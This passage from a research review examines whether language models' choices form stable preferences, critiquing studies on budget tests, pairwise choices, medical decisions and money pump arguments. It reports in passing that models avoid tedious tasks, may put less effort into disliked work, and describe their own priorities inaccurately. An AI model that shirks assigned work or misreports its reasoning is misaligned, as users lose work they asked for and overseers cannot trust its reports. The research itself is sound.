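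Wang and colleagues suggest that a single long prompt leaves models less room to reason step by step. The results can't show how much the models relied on their earlier answers, because those answers were visible in both formats. Even in the single prompt, a model writing its tenth allocation can read the previous nine. Using a fresh conversation for each budget would distinguish a stable way of choosing from copying earlier answers.

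The near-perfect scores with 21 options suggest that larger models do not share one of GPT-3.5's weaknesses. But the researchers did not test these models with the reversed prices, which had produced GPT-3.5's lowest score.

### Do expert personas make a model inconsistent?

That study also tested each of its four models under 14 personas, which varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. No persona significantly changed any model's CCEI. Chen and colleagues had found the same for demographic personas with GPT-3.5.

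Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reported the opposite. Wen used OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, to create a biotechnology expert, an economist and a "basic" agent with no specialty. The mean CCEI was 0.127 for the biotechnologist and 0.298 for the economist, while two versions of the basic agent scored 0.916 and 0.850. Wen concludes that experts put professional priorities ahead of economic ones. Andrews cites the study as evidence that giving a model a specialized role makes it much less consistent.

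The personas may differ in some way that matters, but three features of Wen's results suggest another explanation.

The basic agent was already much less consistent than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 in Wang and colleagues' baseline, so something other than expertise must have lowered its scores. One possible cause is memory, since Wen started new conversation threads to remove the influence of earlier ones. If each budget had its own thread, the model had no access to its previous allocations, whereas the models in Wang and colleagues' study did.

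Memory can't explain the experts' scores, which are far below the 0.72 that random choosers averaged on Chen and colleagues' budgets. In those budgets, a good never cost more than ten times as much in one question as in another, so nobody who spends all the points can score below 0.1. The biotechnologist's average of 0.127 would be close to that limit. Professional priorities wouldn't explain this either, because an agent that always spent everything on laboratory safety would be perfectly consistent.

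Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Wen's table lists 88 GARP violations for the biotechnologist, who took the test 100 times. If that means 88 failed runs, the other 12 scored 1, and the failed runs must have averaged less than 0.01 for the mean to be 0.127. The same table lists a score of 0.873 and three violations for GPT-3.5 in the 2023 study, but Chen and colleagues reported a score of at least 0.997.

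A plausible cause is an error in recording or scoring the answers. The agents could answer in either quantities or shares of the budget, and confusing the two would produce severe contradictions. Until someone reruns the expert personas and checks the answers, Wang and colleagues' result is the better evidence.

In a separate set of games about sharing and risk, Wang and colleagues found that personas significantly changed 36% of the model decisions compared. Occupations had more effect than other traits.

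### Moral questions as budgets

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied GARP to moral opinions, even though they have no prices and nobody wants to agree as much as possible with every moral claim. A model rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to risk harming a few people to save many.

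In each constrained round, the model had to choose among sets of five ratings with the same total cost. For example, a round might start from complete disagreement with all five statements, a rating of 0 on each. Each step toward agreement cost 2 on the first statement and 1 on the others, and the total had to be 12. The model could then rate every statement 2, or rate the first statement 3, the next three 2 and the last one 0. Other rounds started from complete agreement, or from disagreement with some statements and agreement with the rest. Seror used five sets of prices for each of the 32 possible starting points, for a total of 160 rounds.

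GARP then works much as it does for groceries, except that "more is better" becomes the assumption that steps away from the starting point improve the answer. To make this assumption plausible, Seror first asked each model for its ratings without constraints. If the budget allowed the model to reach those ratings from a given starting point, the round used the opposite starting point instead.

Models often make arithmetic mistakes when they have to meet a constraint themselves, so in each round Seror gave them a menu of 100 options, drawn at random from the 521 that cost exactly 12. The menu usually left out the option that a model with a perfectly stable moral ranking would rank highest. It also left out all the cheaper options, which the test assumes the model rejected. Some violations are therefore unavoidable, and Seror treats the resulting CCEIs as lower bounds.

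Instead of requiring a high score, Seror compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from the same menus. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the simulated choosers scored at least as high. Seven of the 39 models passed:

| Model | CCEI | Random choosers scoring at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental version) | 0.417 | 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.400 | 0.8% |
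| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 0.400 | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.389 | 3.5% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 0.385 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.333 | 4.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.385 | 4.9% |

None of the 39 models came close to satisfying GARP. Seror describes the seven that passed the comparison with random choosers as having approximately stable moral preferences, but the evidence for this is thin. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed, and the results don't show which passes were luck. For each of the five lowest-ranked models, more than 95% of the random choosers did at least as well, though ties may account for some of this. Passing also had no obvious relation to ability. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, passed, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B did not.

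Seror also estimated each passing model's ideal ratings, which ranged from 2.2 to 3.06, all close to the neutral midpoint of 2.5. Llama 3.2 1B had strongly disagreed with all five statements when it could answer freely, but its estimated ideals were also close to neutral. Seror sees this difference as a possible sign of self-censorship. Random choices would also produce near-neutral estimates, because the starting points are spread evenly around the midpoint and picks from the menus would average out near it. Mistral Medium added a note to an answer saying that it was "just a random selection".

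A researcher could find out how much the menus lowered the scores by simulating a chooser with a fixed moral ranking and giving it the same 100 options in each round. If the simulated chooser scored 0.9, the models' 0.4 would mean that their answers were mostly noise, but if it scored 0.45, the best models would be nearly as consistent as the test can measure.

### More goods and current models

Seror's test uses five statements, which makes it one of the few tests of language models with more than two dimensions. Andrews notes that Chen and colleagues' two-good design detected inconsistency well enough for their purposes, but that GARP could be a more demanding test with more goods and budgets. Aguiar and Kashaev used three goods with a forecasting system similar to a language model, but it predicted people's purchases rather than making its own. Fine-tuning it on artificial purchases that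 satisfied GARP raised the share of people whose choices it predicted well from 24% to 35%.

No published GARP test appears to cover the strongest models of 2026. The closest recent work, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), asked twelve models to pick investments from short menus that listed each one's expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments almost perfectly consistently, but changing an option's position or adding a third option that was clearly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The models chose from menus, not budgets, so their choices have no CCEI, but the results suggest that models newer than GPT-3.5 are still sensitive to how options are presented.

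### Simple rules that pass

A model can get a perfect CCEI even if its choices don't depend on what the goods are. The table shows how five simple rules divide 100 points when account A returns $0.80 a point and account B returns $0.20. Each rule maximizes a utility function of a and b, the dollars from the two accounts, so its choices satisfy GARP on any list of budgets.

| Rule | Points in A and B | Dollars from A and B | Utility function |
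|---|---|---|---|
| Split the points evenly | 50, 50 | 40, 10 | ab |
| Put everything in A | 100, 0 | 80, 0 | a |
| Put everything in the account with the higher return | 100, 0 | 80, 0 | a + b |
| Split the points in proportion to the returns | 80, 20 | 64, 4 | √a + √b |
| Make the two payoffs equal | 20, 80 | 16, 16 | the smaller of a and b |

GPT-3.5 seems to have used the fourth rule. Chen and colleagues fitted a standard utility function to its answers. One number in the function measures the weight on the first good, and another measures how readily the chooser substitutes one good for the other. If both numbers are 0.5, the function implies splitting the points exactly in proportion to the returns. The estimates for GPT-3.5 were between 0.50 and 0.51 for the weight and between 0.47 and 0.52 for substitution in all four domains. In a sample answer to a practice question about sharing,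 with returns of $0.80 and $0.20, the model gave itself 80 points and the stranger 20.

A chooser is unlikely to have the same attitude to financial risk, waiting a month for money, giving money to strangers, and eating tomatoes instead of meat. People's estimated substitution was 0.98 for money now or in a month, since most took whichever paid more, but between 0.33 and 0.39 in the other domains. A rule that uses only the two numbers in the question would give the same answers in every domain, and GPT-3.5 nearly did.

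The same rule could explain why demographic personas had no effect on GPT-3.5's estimated preferences. A model that divides points in proportion to two numbers would make the same choices whether it was told to be a child or a pensioner. Chen and colleagues instead find the lack of effect reassuring, because it suggests that the model doesn't make worse decisions for some groups.

To rule out the possibility that the model was passing in some trivial way, the researchers checked that it bought less of a good when its price rose. That check can't detect most of these rules. Someone who always splits the points evenly will automatically get fewer dollars from an account when its return falls, and would have a perfect correlation of −1.

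Newer models may have similar habits. In Wang and colleagues' games, GPT-4o gave away exactly half its money in all 100 runs of a sharing task. DeepSeek-V3 always contributed half its endowment to a group project and always opened half the boxes in a game about risk. These answers could reflect a preference for fairness and moderation, or just a tendency to answer "half". The models' near-perfect CCEIs fit either explanation, and adding goods wouldn't distinguish between them, because splitting a budget evenly among ten goods also satisfies GARP.

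Changing the wording is a better way to expose such rules, provided the experimenter tests the choices from both wordings together. Suppose a model always divides its points in proportion to the two numbers it reads. In the standard wording, with returns of $0.50 and $0.125 per point, it puts in 80 and 20 points and gets $40 and $2.50. In the reversed wording, with prices of 1 and 10 points per dollar, it puts in about 9 and 91 points and gets about $9.09 from each account. The model would score 1 on a test of either wording alone. But each pair of payoffs was affordable, with points left over, when the model chose the other, so the two choices together violate GARP, with a CCEI of about 0.91.

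An experimenter can also change a detail in the prompt that should affect a model's preferences but not a numerical rule. The prompt could say that the household in the food task is vegetarian, or that the stranger in the sharing task is a millionaire. A model that still divided its points in proportion to the returns would keep its perfect score, even though in the food task it would be buying meat for a vegetarian household.

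## Do language models' pairwise choices form stable preferences?

Budget questions only work for things that come in amounts, but a forced choice can compare anything that can be described in a sentence, such as a coffee mug, a discovery in physics and the model's own shutdown. Researchers have therefore used forced choices to test whether a single ranking explains a model's answers on every subject.

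The early evidence mostly favored stable preferences. Song and colleagues had ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between gambles, including the ones Tversky used in 1969. They ran 600 statistical tests on the choices and found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11, all from versions fine-tuned for conversation. These models are long out of date, and the tests were easy to pass because a model choosing at random would also pass them.

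### The claim that coherence grows with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Utility Engineering* that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable, and several later studies respond to this claim. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and treated the share of answers for an outcome as the probability of choosing it.

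Comparing all 500 outcomes with each other would take 124,750 pairs. The researchers used about 9,000, picking the ones they expected to be most informative, and then fitted a utility function. In their version, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is

P(A, B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

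where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. Suppose the means of A and B differ by 1. If both variances are 0.5, the model picks A about 84% of the time, and if both are 2, it picks A about 69% of the time. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this one allows a chooser to be sure about some outcomes and vague about others.

As a baseline, the researchers fitted the same kind of utility function to random answers:

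| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in a choice | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Logarithm of the cycle rate | −0.484 | −1.61 |

Random answers have a confidence above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split ten and ten. If the logarithms in the last row are to base 10, random answers form cycles in about 33% of triads and GPT-4o's answers in about 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues report that the rate fell below 1% for the largest models.

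They measured scale mainly by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Across models, the correlation between these scores and the share of choices predicted correctly was 0.76. A higher MMLU score can come from more parameters, better data or more fine-tuning, so the correlation doesn't show which of these makes choices more coherent.

The researchers also had models compare gambles. Expected utility theory requires the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its possible results, and more capable models came closer to this. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, although models that used more reasoning did substantially better. Together, these axioms guarantee that choices between gambles maximize expected utility. One of them, independence, requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefer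 a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. The two findings are compatible because the average error can shrink as models become more capable while many individual choices still violate the axioms.

### Fitting old choices and predicting new ones

A good fit is weak evidence of a preference if the utility function has many adjustable numbers, and this one has 1,000 for 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues therefore held back some pairs and checked whether the fitted utilities predicted the model's choices on them. Utilities fitted to random answers wouldn't predict those choices better than chance, so GPT-4o's 92% is evidence that most of its answers on this list follow a single order.

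The held-out pairs were new combinations of outcome descriptions already used to fit the utility function. The function could therefore predict the choice between the parrot and a sum of money from how each ranked against other outcomes. Many such pairs are also easy to predict because the two outcomes are far apart in the ranking, and accuracy on close pairs could be much lower than 92%. The fitted utilities can't predict anything about an outcome that wasn't on the list, such as a healthier parrot.

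Utilities fitted to forced choices also help predict free answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models named that option more than 60% of the time, far more often than if they had picked at random, but they still often named something else.

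### Options that only get better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether preferences extend to new options. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. The versions were supposed to differ in only one property. A ladder about a generator, for example, might run from one that rarely starts to one that never fails.

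If a model prefers the fifth version to the fourth and picks the fourth over some unrelated outcome, it should also pick the fifth over that outcome. If it doesn't, its three choices form a cycle. This test uses the approach described earlier for annotators, in which an auditor adds comparisons that nobody would dispute.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 146 ladders, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked them. The 100 ladders kept after this check were used to test 16 model configurations, some of which were the same model with reasoning on or off. Each configuration compared all seven versions in each ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per configuration, each showing how often the model picked each of the seven versions over one statement. A curve passed if it never fell from one version to the next.

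On average, 59.5% of curves passed (range 10.1% to 80.1%). But when models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models can order the versions correctly but don't apply that order reliably when comparing them with something else.

The two percentages exaggerate the difference, because a curve fails if any of its six steps goes down, while the 97.3% counts each answer separately. If falls were independent and equally likely at every step, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that only about 8% of steps went down. If a single wrong answer also failed a whole ladder of direct comparisons, the models would pass only 54% of ladders, although each pass would require 42 correct answers. The gap is still large for some models, such as GPT-5.4 with reasoning, which ordered 85 of the 100 ladders perfectly but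 had only 58.6% of its curves pass.

Some falls may also come from the ladders, because a step can change something besides the intended property. For example, a generator that never fails could also sound more expensive. GPT-5.5 checked the original 146 ladders for such steps and found only nine that were clearly clean throughout. Another 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers didn't drop any ladder for that reason. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore contain a step that might have changed something else. This concern is limited, because the researchers kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 also put all seven versions in the right order.

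Among models without reasoning, pass rates ranged from about 40% for religion and personal freedom to 68% for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. But there was only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so the differences could just as easily come from the particular ladders.

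### How much could be noise?

A model whose true win rates rise at every step can still fail, because 20 trials give only a rough estimate of each rate. The table shows how often measured curves would pass if all the trials were independent:

| True win rates for the seven versions | Curves that never fall |
|---|---|
| 50% for every version | 0.2% |
| 35% to 65%, in equal steps | 4% |
| 20% to 80%, in equal steps | 19% |
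| 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75%, 90% | 40% |
| 0% for every version, or 100% for every version | 100% |

The fourth row is Ajayi and colleagues' example of a curve that passes the test. A model with those true win rates would fail it 60% of the time.

Noise of this size could explain even the lowest score in the study, which came from the base version of GLM-4.5, before it was fine-tuned to follow instructions. Only 10.1% of its curves passed, but its curves overall were very close to ones that only rise or only fall, with an average fit of 0.964, where 1 is a perfect fit.

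The trials were not independent, however. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer each time, so ten repeats with the options in the same order should nearly always agree. A win rate will usually be 0% or 100%, or 50% if the answer depends on which option comes first. The 20 trials therefore carry little more information than two, and random sampling can't explain many of the falls in win rate. A fall usually means that improving an option made the model's most likely answer less favorable to it. Long reasoning can still vary between runs at temperature 0, so results from the models that reasoned may be noisier.

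The base model's score of 10.1% is not comparable with the other scores, and it doesn't show that fine-tuning made models more coherent. About 90% of the base model's curves failed, but the average fit was 0.964. A curve that mostly rises but fails can have a fit of at most about 0.92 if its win rates are all 0%, 50% or 100%, so the base model must have had finer win rates and mostly small falls. The researchers scored this model from the probabilities it gave to the two answers, which probably produced the finer values. A drop from 50.2% to 50.1% would then count as a failure, whereas a model that simply answers "A" or "B" would show no change.

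An appendix to the paper instead describes the base model's curves as trending strongly in the wrong direction. This conflicts with the paper's test for a rising trend, which was significant for 87.4% of the same curves. The appendix also describes a resampling check that could help separate noise from real reversals, but gives no results for it. Reporting the size of each fall would help too, since a drop from 100% to 0% is a much clearer contradiction than a drop from 100% to 50%.

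### Reasoning, size and flat curves

Six models took the ladder test both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Curves that pass, without and with reasoning | Curves with a significant rise, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3%, 58.2% | 86.1%, 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1%, 74.3% | 82.3%, 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3%, 58.6% | 77.2%, 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0%, 80.1% | 63.5%, 58.0% |
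| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9%, 74.0% | 89.6%, 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5%, 70.7% | 79.1%, 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six, with large gains for the GPT-5.4 models. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning beat the full model without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning affects coherence more than scale does. They also suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make them more coherent.

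The benefit of reasoning is less certain given the last column, where reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant upward trend in all six models. A flat curve passes the test, so a model can improve its score by ignoring the quality of the option. For example, it might reason that human welfare always matters more than money and then pick the welfare statement however small the improvement. With reasoning, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves passed but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22% passed without a significant rise.

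A consistent priority of this kind is a reasonable preference, but it makes the test easier to pass. A fairer comparison would use statements that each model finds about as good as the middle version of the ladder, so that moving up the ladder should change its choice. If reasoning still raised the pass rate, we could be more confident that it helps models apply their preferences consistently.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

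If a model says it would like a parrot, its answer has no consequences for it. Researchers often call such answers stated preferences and reserve "revealed preferences" for choices that have consequences. People's stated and revealed preferences often differ, so models' might too.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then do the one they picked. (A different team, also cited as Wang and colleagues, ran the budget tests.) In one experiment, the models chose between two questions drawn from a set of 200 in ten categories. In another, they chose between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on real occupations. The researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, but didn't tell the models this before they chose.

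The models' preferences were strong and similar. They tended to choose explaining concepts and to avoid making ethical judgments or recommending products. Wang and colleagues expressed the strength of these preferences in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, on which a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. The most and least popular categories were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose the more popular one about 97% of the time.

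In a third experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, the models were more likely to choose the shorter version for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. Saving effort can't fully explain this, because the longer version took twice as much work in both cases. The difference was larger in more capable models.

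Having models do the work makes their choices more like purchases. But a shopper who picks the wrong basket ends up with less money and worse food, whereas the experiment is partly meant to test whether alphabetizing 160 words makes a model worse off at all. The choices matter to users either way, because an assistant that can pick its own tasks may leave the tedious ones undone.

### Is position bias a kind of incoherence?

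Wang and colleagues also counted cycles and found that, on the questions, more capable models had fewer. The correlation between the logarithm of the cycle rate and a general index of capability was −0.67. This result supports Mazeika and colleagues' claim with different models, different options and real tasks.

But many models had a strong position bias. It was strongest in Llama 3.3 70B. When that model would otherwise be equally likely to choose either of two professional tasks, the odds that it would pick the one listed first were 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order, so a model that always picks the first one produces cycles in about a quarter of triads, as would an annotator who always picks the answer on the left.

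They repeated the analysis without the models whose position bias was at least 200 Elo points, which is enough for a model to choose the option in one position 76% of the time when both are equally attractive. On the questions, 14 models remained and the correlation weakened slightly, to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened more, from −0.65 to −0.43, and was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, 13 models remained and the correlation was only −0.25. With so few models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.70 to +0.35, so the data are consistent with either a strong negative correlation or no correlation.

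Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models. They argue that it doesn't matter whether cycles come from position bias or inconsistent utilities, because the models "are incoherent either way".

This is a good answer for someone who has to rely on a model's choices. If the order of two options can change the decision, whoever writes the list can steer the model. But it is a poor answer to whether the model has a stable ranking. Suppose a model ranks three tasks A, B and C, with a gap of 200 Elo points between neighbors, and chooses once from each pair in random order:

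| Position bias | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 200 Elo points | 14% |
| 400 Elo points | 21% |

The model's underlying scores are the same in all three rows, but a strong position bias doubles the number of cycles. A lower cycle rate in more capable models can therefore mean that their preferences are more coherent, or only that the order of the options affects their choices less. An experimenter can separate these two explanations by asking about every pair in both orders.

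Wang and colleagues did correct for position when measuring the strength of preferences, which also increased with capability (correlations of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for professional tasks). More capable models therefore seem to have more definite preferences even after this correction. Strength is not quite the same as coherence, though, because they calculated it from fitted Bradley–Terry scores, which can never form a cycle.

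Models that could reason before answering had less position bias on average. On the questions, their bias averaged 94 Elo points, compared with 230 for models that couldn't reason. On the professional tasks, the averages were 101 and 417. All six of the models removed from the question analysis answered without reasoning, as did six of the seven removed from the task analysis. The models that could reason were also more capable, averaging 42 on the capability index compared with 26 for the others, so some of the apparent effect of capability could be an effect of reasoning.

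### What models say their priorities are

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' decisions with the models' descriptions of their own priorities. They gave four models medical cases and asked each model to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked how likely the illness was. They used both answers to estimate how much weight the model's decisions gave to each kind of mistake.

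Suppose missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is half as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of illness is p, the expected losses are 4p for ruling it out, 1 − p for diagnosing it and 0.5 for deferring. The best policy is to rule the illness out below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. A model that switches between decisions at other probabilities must weight the mistakes differently.

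The researchers then asked the models to state these costs themselves. The table shows the share of decisions consistent with each set of costs. For the last column, they added each model's earlier probability estimate to the prompt and estimated its costs again.

| Model | Stated costs | Costs estimated from decisions | Estimated costs, with the probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
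| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models described their own priorities inaccurately, usually overstating how much more weight they gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm. Asking about a specific case instead of the general task made little difference for most models.

Yamin and colleagues appear to have fitted the estimated costs to the same decisions they used to score them, which gives the costs an advantage in this comparison. The advantage is probably small, since there were only three costs to fit. A larger concern is that in some settings the models almost always deferred. Any set of costs with a low enough cost for deferring would match those decisions, and so would a rule that ignores the patient. Comparing the scores with those of a rule that always predicts the most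 common decision would show how much the estimated costs improve the predictions.

The last column also shows that the models' priorities were fairly consistent within each prompt but changed between prompts. Adding the probability gave the model no new information about the patient, because the model had already produced the number from the same facts. Yet models deferred less often, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. Their decisions fit a set of penalties better than before, but it was a different set.

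### Do measured preferences predict behavior?

Yamin and colleagues also used the estimated costs to predict how much a model's decisions would improve if the prompt told it which costs to use. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56, so the estimates had some predictive value beyond the decisions they came from. But the models didn't always follow the instruction. The estimated costs moved away from the ones in the prompt in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

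The same method failed when Yamin and colleagues instead gave models the true probability of illness. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. The method assumed that the costs would stay the same, but they changed along with the probability. With the new costs, the correlation rose to 0.75, but the researchers could estimate those costs only after seeing the decisions they wanted to predict.

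Wang and colleagues found that models' forced choices resembled what they wrote about freely. They first let the models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would lead to similar essays. In forced choices, nearly every model preferred these questions to every category of real questions from Quora. But a language model wrote the invented questions and people wrote the Quora questions, so the models may simply prefer text written by a language model.

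A preference can also be real but too weak to change how hard a model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' performance by using things they preferred as incentives but, according to Wang and colleagues, found no reliable effect. In people, this would suggest that the reward wasn't worth the effort, but in a model it could also mean that the answer to "which would you prefer?" has little to do with whatever controls the quality of its work. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama and colleagues, 2026) examines the same connection, and Wang and colleagues cite it for the worry that models could put less effort into tasks they don't like.

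### Where the studies really disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how each study scores the same behavior. Consider a model that answers "A" to every question, whatever the options are:

| Study | Result for a model that always answers "A" |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Indifferent between all outcomes, with the lowest possible confidence |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Every curve passes, because all seven win rates are 50% |
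| Wang and colleagues | Cycles in about 25% of triads |

Such a model would be perfectly coherent on the ladder test but would do as badly as random choice on the cycle test. Ajayi and colleagues would still notice the problem, because the model would pick the better version in only half of the direct comparisons.

The low cycle rates in Mazeika and colleagues' study don't conflict with the failures on the ladders either. A model can order 500 very different outcomes well enough to avoid most cycles and still be unreliable when an option changes slightly. The ladders test many more close comparisons, where mistakes are more likely. The medical decisions test whether priorities stay the same when the prompt changes, so the low cycle rates don't rule out the shifts that Yamin and colleagues found.

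The studies conflict over whether models become more coherent with scale. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues find that they do, while Ajayi and colleagues do not find this pattern. Coherence may rise quickly among weak models and then level off, which would explain the conflict. Mazeika and colleagues included a model with 0.5 billion parameters, while the smallest that Ajayi and colleagues tested had 3 billion and came from a newer generation. Another possible explanation is that more capable models are better at separating very different options but no better at choosing between options they value almost equally. The evidence against an effect of scale is also limited, since it comes largely from three sizes of GPT-5.4.

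The newest models in these studies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest models at the end of that year. A study could settle the dispute by testing the same models on both a broad list of outcomes and a set of ladders. It would present every pair in both orders, with reasoning on and off, and repeat the questions in different words. If the cycle rate fell with scale when reasoning was off and the order effects were averaged out, Mazeika and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger. If it fell only when reasoning was on, developers could get most of the benefit from a small model that reasons before answering.

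## What a violation implies

The best-known objection to preference cycles is the money pump argument. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay again and again for trades that return them to where they started, so such preferences seem irrational. But an auditor sees only choices, and an annotator or a language model can make choices that form a cycle without having cyclic preferences. The auditor therefore has to find the cause of a violation before deciding what it means.

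### The money pump argument

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates the argument with a job offer in 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate thinks one step up in rank is worth $500, and so prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But a $1,000 difference in salary outweighs two steps in rank, so the candidate also prefers assistant to full. The dean charges $20 for each swap:

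| Swap | Contract given up | Contract received | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full, $5,000 | Assistant, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant, $6,000 | Associate, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | Associate, $5,500 | Full, $5,000 | $60 |

The candidate now has the original contract again but $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades. The money pump index measures the size of a violation by how much money could be extracted this way.

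The argument assumes that the candidate will pay for each swap, won't foresee the loss, and won't change their preferences to avoid it. Each of these assumptions can be challenged.

A candidate who never pays for anything can't lose money. Gustafsson replies that anyone who prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, so they should give up at least a tiny amount to get it. The dean can charge a cent instead of $20, or ask for something other than money that the candidate cares about.

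A candidate who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid the loss. They can predict that if they accept the second swap, they will also accept the third and end up with the full professorship and less money. They prefer the assistant professorship to that, so they pay for the first swap and refuse the second. The $20 they spend is an ordinary purchase of a contract they prefer to the one they had.

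Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer this objection with a different series of offers. The dean first offers to go away for $20 and leave the candidate with the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers a free swap for the associate professorship, and if they refuse that, a free swap for the assistant professorship. A candidate who plans ahead starts from the last offer:

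1. At the last offer, they would take the assistant professorship, which they prefer to the full one.
2. At the second offer, they are therefore choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate.
3. At the first offer, they are therefore choosing between associate and paying $20 to stay a full professor. They prefer to pay.

The candidate knows exactly what is coming and still pays for something they already had. Earlier money pumps against people with foresight assumed that the candidate would keep choosing rationally even after making an irrational choice. This one does not need that assumption, because each choice in the list would end the series.

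A real candidate might notice the pattern and change their mind about the contracts. Gustafsson agrees that this would stop the dean, but argues that the original preferences still seem irrational if the candidate must change them to avoid being exploited.

The candidate could also keep their preferences and stick to a plan of refusing every offer. Gustafsson objects that at the last offer, this means choosing the full professorship while preferring the assistant one. The objection assumes that only the options still open should matter, so that a past plan is no reason to do anything. Some people will reject that assumption, and a developer could program an AI agent never to pay for something it already has. In the dean's second series, though, such an agent would refuse to pay the $20 and then accept the associate professorship. It would lose no money but end up with a contract it likes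 less than the one it started with.

The argument also doesn't show that cyclic preferences are likely to cost anyone money. Gustafsson counts preferences as irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, however rare. A developer may care more about how often such situations arise.

### Cycles with ties

Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump argument covers only cycles in which every preference is strict. A violation of GARP needs only one strict preference in the cycle, and the rest can be ties.

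Gustafsson gives the example of someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one and two lumps of sugar, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. They are indifferent within the first two pairs but not the third. To turn this into a strict cycle, suppose a ball drawn from an urn decides how many lumps they get:

| Gamble | Red ball | White ball | Blue ball |
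|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| 2 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| 3 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 if the ball is red and just as good if it isn't, so the coffee drinker should prefer gamble 1. For the same reason, they should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. The dean's method now works on the gambles.

### Exploiting language models

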